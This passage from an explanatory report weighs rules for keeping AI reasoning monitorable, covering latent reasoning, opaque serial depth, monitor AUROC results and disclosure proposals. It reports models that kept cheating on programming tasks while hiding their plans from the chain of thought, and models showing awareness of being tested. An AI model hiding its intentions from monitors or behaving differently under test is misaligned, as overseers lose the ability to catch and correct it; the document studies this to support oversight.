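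The result depends on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood, 2026) counts text as readable if the model first learned the meaning of its tokens from material that people can understand, even if later training makes the text terse or garbled. A developer can therefore calculate the depth before training begins, but a model with a low depth may still write reasoning that nobody can follow.

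### An experiment with readable and latent reasoning

A model that reasons latently may still be possible to monitor, because an overseer may be able to learn something from its internals. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested this in August by comparing a version of a small Llama model that wrote its reasoning with two that reasoned latently. The latent versions did somewhat worse at mathematics (about 56% correct, against 62%) and slightly better on everyday questions.

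Each model answered every question twice, once with a hint in which the user suggested the right answer. If the hint made the model switch to that answer, Ferreira and colleagues counted the model as having relied on the hint. A monitor saw only the model's response to the hinted question and had to judge whether the model had relied on the hint. Some models ignored the hints at first, so the team trained all of them to use hints more often.

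On mathematics questions, monitors that read the written reasoning did well because it often contradicted the model's answer. When the model relied on the hint, its answer differed from the last step of its working 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. Such contradictions were less common on everyday questions, because a model can write plausible support for almost any answer to them.

The next table gives AUROC scores on questions from a different source than the monitors' training data. The text monitor read latent reasoning through a rough translation of the internal numbers into words.

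| Model | Monitor reads | Mathematics | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Text | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Internal numbers | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Latent reasoning (CODI) | Translated text | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Latent reasoning (CODI) | Internal numbers | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Latent reasoning (SIM-CoT) | Translated text | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Latent reasoning (SIM-CoT) | Internal numbers | 0.85 | 0.53 |

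Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the type of task and the monitor's access to internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words. This is good news for overseeing latent models, though the monitors did not always work as well on new material. On everyday questions from the new source, the scores of monitors that read internal numbers fell by 0.17 and 0.25 for the two latent models, but by only 0.05 for the model that wrote its reasoning. Lie-detecting probes also did worse on unfamiliar lies.

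SIM-CoT was also auditable by design in a small way, because its developers trained a translator alongside it to turn each latent state into a readable step. But on everyday questions, the translator kept producing the same empty phrase beginning with "People", which shows that a built-in tool for reading a model does not guarantee that anyone can read it.

The model had only about a billion weights, the team tested a single kind of behaviour, and neither latent version used recurrent depth. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about Astra. Detecting that a model copied a hint is also much easier than discovering a long hidden plan.

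### Forbidding some architectures

A regulator could ban latent reasoning in frontier models or limit their opaque serial depth, and could enforce either rule before training starts, when the developer can still change the design cheaply. After training, the developer has spent a great deal on the model and has strong reasons to release it.

A ban would also help developers who want to keep reasoning readable but fear losing customers to cheaper rivals. Delaney and colleagues call the cost of staying readable the "monitorability tax". If every company has to pay it, none loses customers by doing so.

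There is also an argument for acting early. Recurrent depth might make what models can do without writing out their reasoning grow faster from one generation to the next, rather than cause a sudden jump. By the time tests showed this clearly, developers might depend on the technique.

The main objection is that a ban might target the wrong thing. If OpenAI is right about the causes, Astra would have become harder to monitor even as an ordinary transformer. A ban would also rule out latent models that people might later learn to monitor well, along with any savings they offered.

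A good rule is also hard to write. A ban on all looping would be too broad, because a 60-layer model that runs its layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary model with 120 layers. A limit on loops per token could be too narrow. In some looped designs, the model can work on one token using numbers stored during the later loops of earlier tokens. A long calculation could then continue from token to token without passing through the text. To catch this, the regulator would have to measure depth over the model's whole answer.

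Even that measure is sometimes misleading. Redwood's method gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro an unusually high depth because of long series of very small calculations, and Redwood considers this a flaw in its definition of depth. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether a limit of 17,000, the most any open model needs, would have blocked Astra, because they don't know Astra's depth.

### Requiring a tested level of monitorability

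A regulator could require that a monitor catch a certain share of deliberately planted misbehaviour, instead of restricting the model's design. The monitor could use the chain of thought, the model's actions, its internals or all of them. A model with latent reasoning could pass if its internals were monitored well, while one that wrote fluent but unfaithful reasoning could fail. A company whose model failed could improve the monitor or undo whatever had made the model harder to check.

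This rule has support inside OpenAI. Pachocki wants "widely mandated safety bars" that third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, and he told reporters that OpenAI was discussing "potential concrete standards" with outside organisations, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). His colleague Micah Carroll said it was in everyone's interest to agree on shared limits. OpenAI has said it will not let monitoring deteriorate beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models behave well, but it has not said what the limit is. If OpenAI set the limit as a number in its published safety framework, auditors in Illinois could eventually check whether the company kept to it.

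For now, few alternatives to monitoring the chain of thought are ready. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, but The Stack reports that Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, said monitoring it has "no good substitute now". A rule that allows any means of monitoring would in practice still depend mainly on written reasoning.

Tests of planted misbehaviour also cover only the problems that testers thought of, whereas a person reading a chain of thought may notice an unexpected one. Testers and developers would argue over how hard to push a model to hide its misbehaviour, just when the developer was eager to release it. The model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, 9.6% of Astra's responses included reasoning that showed awareness of a possible test, compared with 2.8% of Sol's.

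The hardest decision would be where to set the pass mark. If the regulator had required new models to be at least as monitorable as Sol, Astra would have failed, and customers would have kept using Sol, which caused unwanted outcomes more than five times as often in OpenAI's basic workplace test. Avoiding that everyday harm was a good reason to release Astra, but the best reason to block it was the risk of rare, deliberate misbehaviour, which tests of ordinary work are unlikely to reveal and overseers would have been more likely to catch in Sol.

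### How a legibility rule can backfire

If regulators simply demand reasoning that looks clear and contains no sign of bad intentions, models may be trained to hide those intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model largely stopped mentioning such plans but went on cheating. Davies and Bearman cite this work when they warn that such penalties push models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour.

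A model can avoid such a penalty by stopping cheating, or by continuing to cheat without writing about it. Training reinforces either response, and the second may be easier to learn. An auditor who counted only the cheating mentioned in the model's written reasoning would have recorded a large improvement while the model was becoming less honest about its work.

Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to make the text presentable.

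A monitorability requirement therefore needs evidence of what the model did besides its written reasoning, as in tests where the examiner has planted the hint or can inspect the altered code. The law would also have to stop developers from training a model to satisfy the monitor. Even a harmless-looking readability score could cause trouble if a company needed a good score to be allowed to sell its model, because it would then have a reason to train for the score.

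### Requiring verified disclosure

A less intrusive rule would leave developers free to choose an architecture but make them publish evidence about it that outsiders had checked. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies do three things:

- report the approximate opaque serial depth of their models;
- share evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own experiments;
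- publish a policy on architectures that allow more latent reasoning, including how they would weigh performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company only uses internally. Developers could then learn about a risky design before they had built products around it. Outside evaluators might not need to see the architecture. Redwood thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. This would protect trade secrets but rely on the honesty of the few people who know the design.

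Davies and Bearman propose five indicators, which they chose from 21 candidates and compared with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish.

| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Practice by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | Some developers have shared raw reasoning with METR |
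| Naturalness | A score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning | Google DeepMind reports this; the others use different measures |
| Faithfulness | Results of tests for rationalisation, scaffolding and steganography | No developer reports a full set |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | All three report something, using different tests |
| Uplift | How much the chain of thought improves on watching actions alone | All three report something, under different conditions |

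No company reports all five indicators, but each has been reported by at least one, so it is evidently possible to produce the information. The access indicator matters most, because outsiders cannot check the other four without the raw reasoning. Developers also have the most reason to resist it. Competitors could train their own models on leaked reasoning, and Anthropic has warned that details of an architecture are especially likely to leak by accident.

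Verified disclosure would have helped with the dispute about Astra. An evaluator could have confirmed or corrected Pachocki's factor of two, and observers could have tracked the figure across models. A developer willing to preserve monitorability could also have seen whether its competitors were doing the same.

But disclosure doesn't stop a release. OpenAI reported the decline in Astra's monitorability, received much criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that reputational pressure may therefore be too weak by itself.

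Regulators could use disclosures to decide when stronger measures apply. Redwood suggests that a significant increase in opaque serial depth might trigger a new outside review of monitorability. Under such a rule, a developer could still build a looped model but would have to let outsiders test how well it can be monitored.
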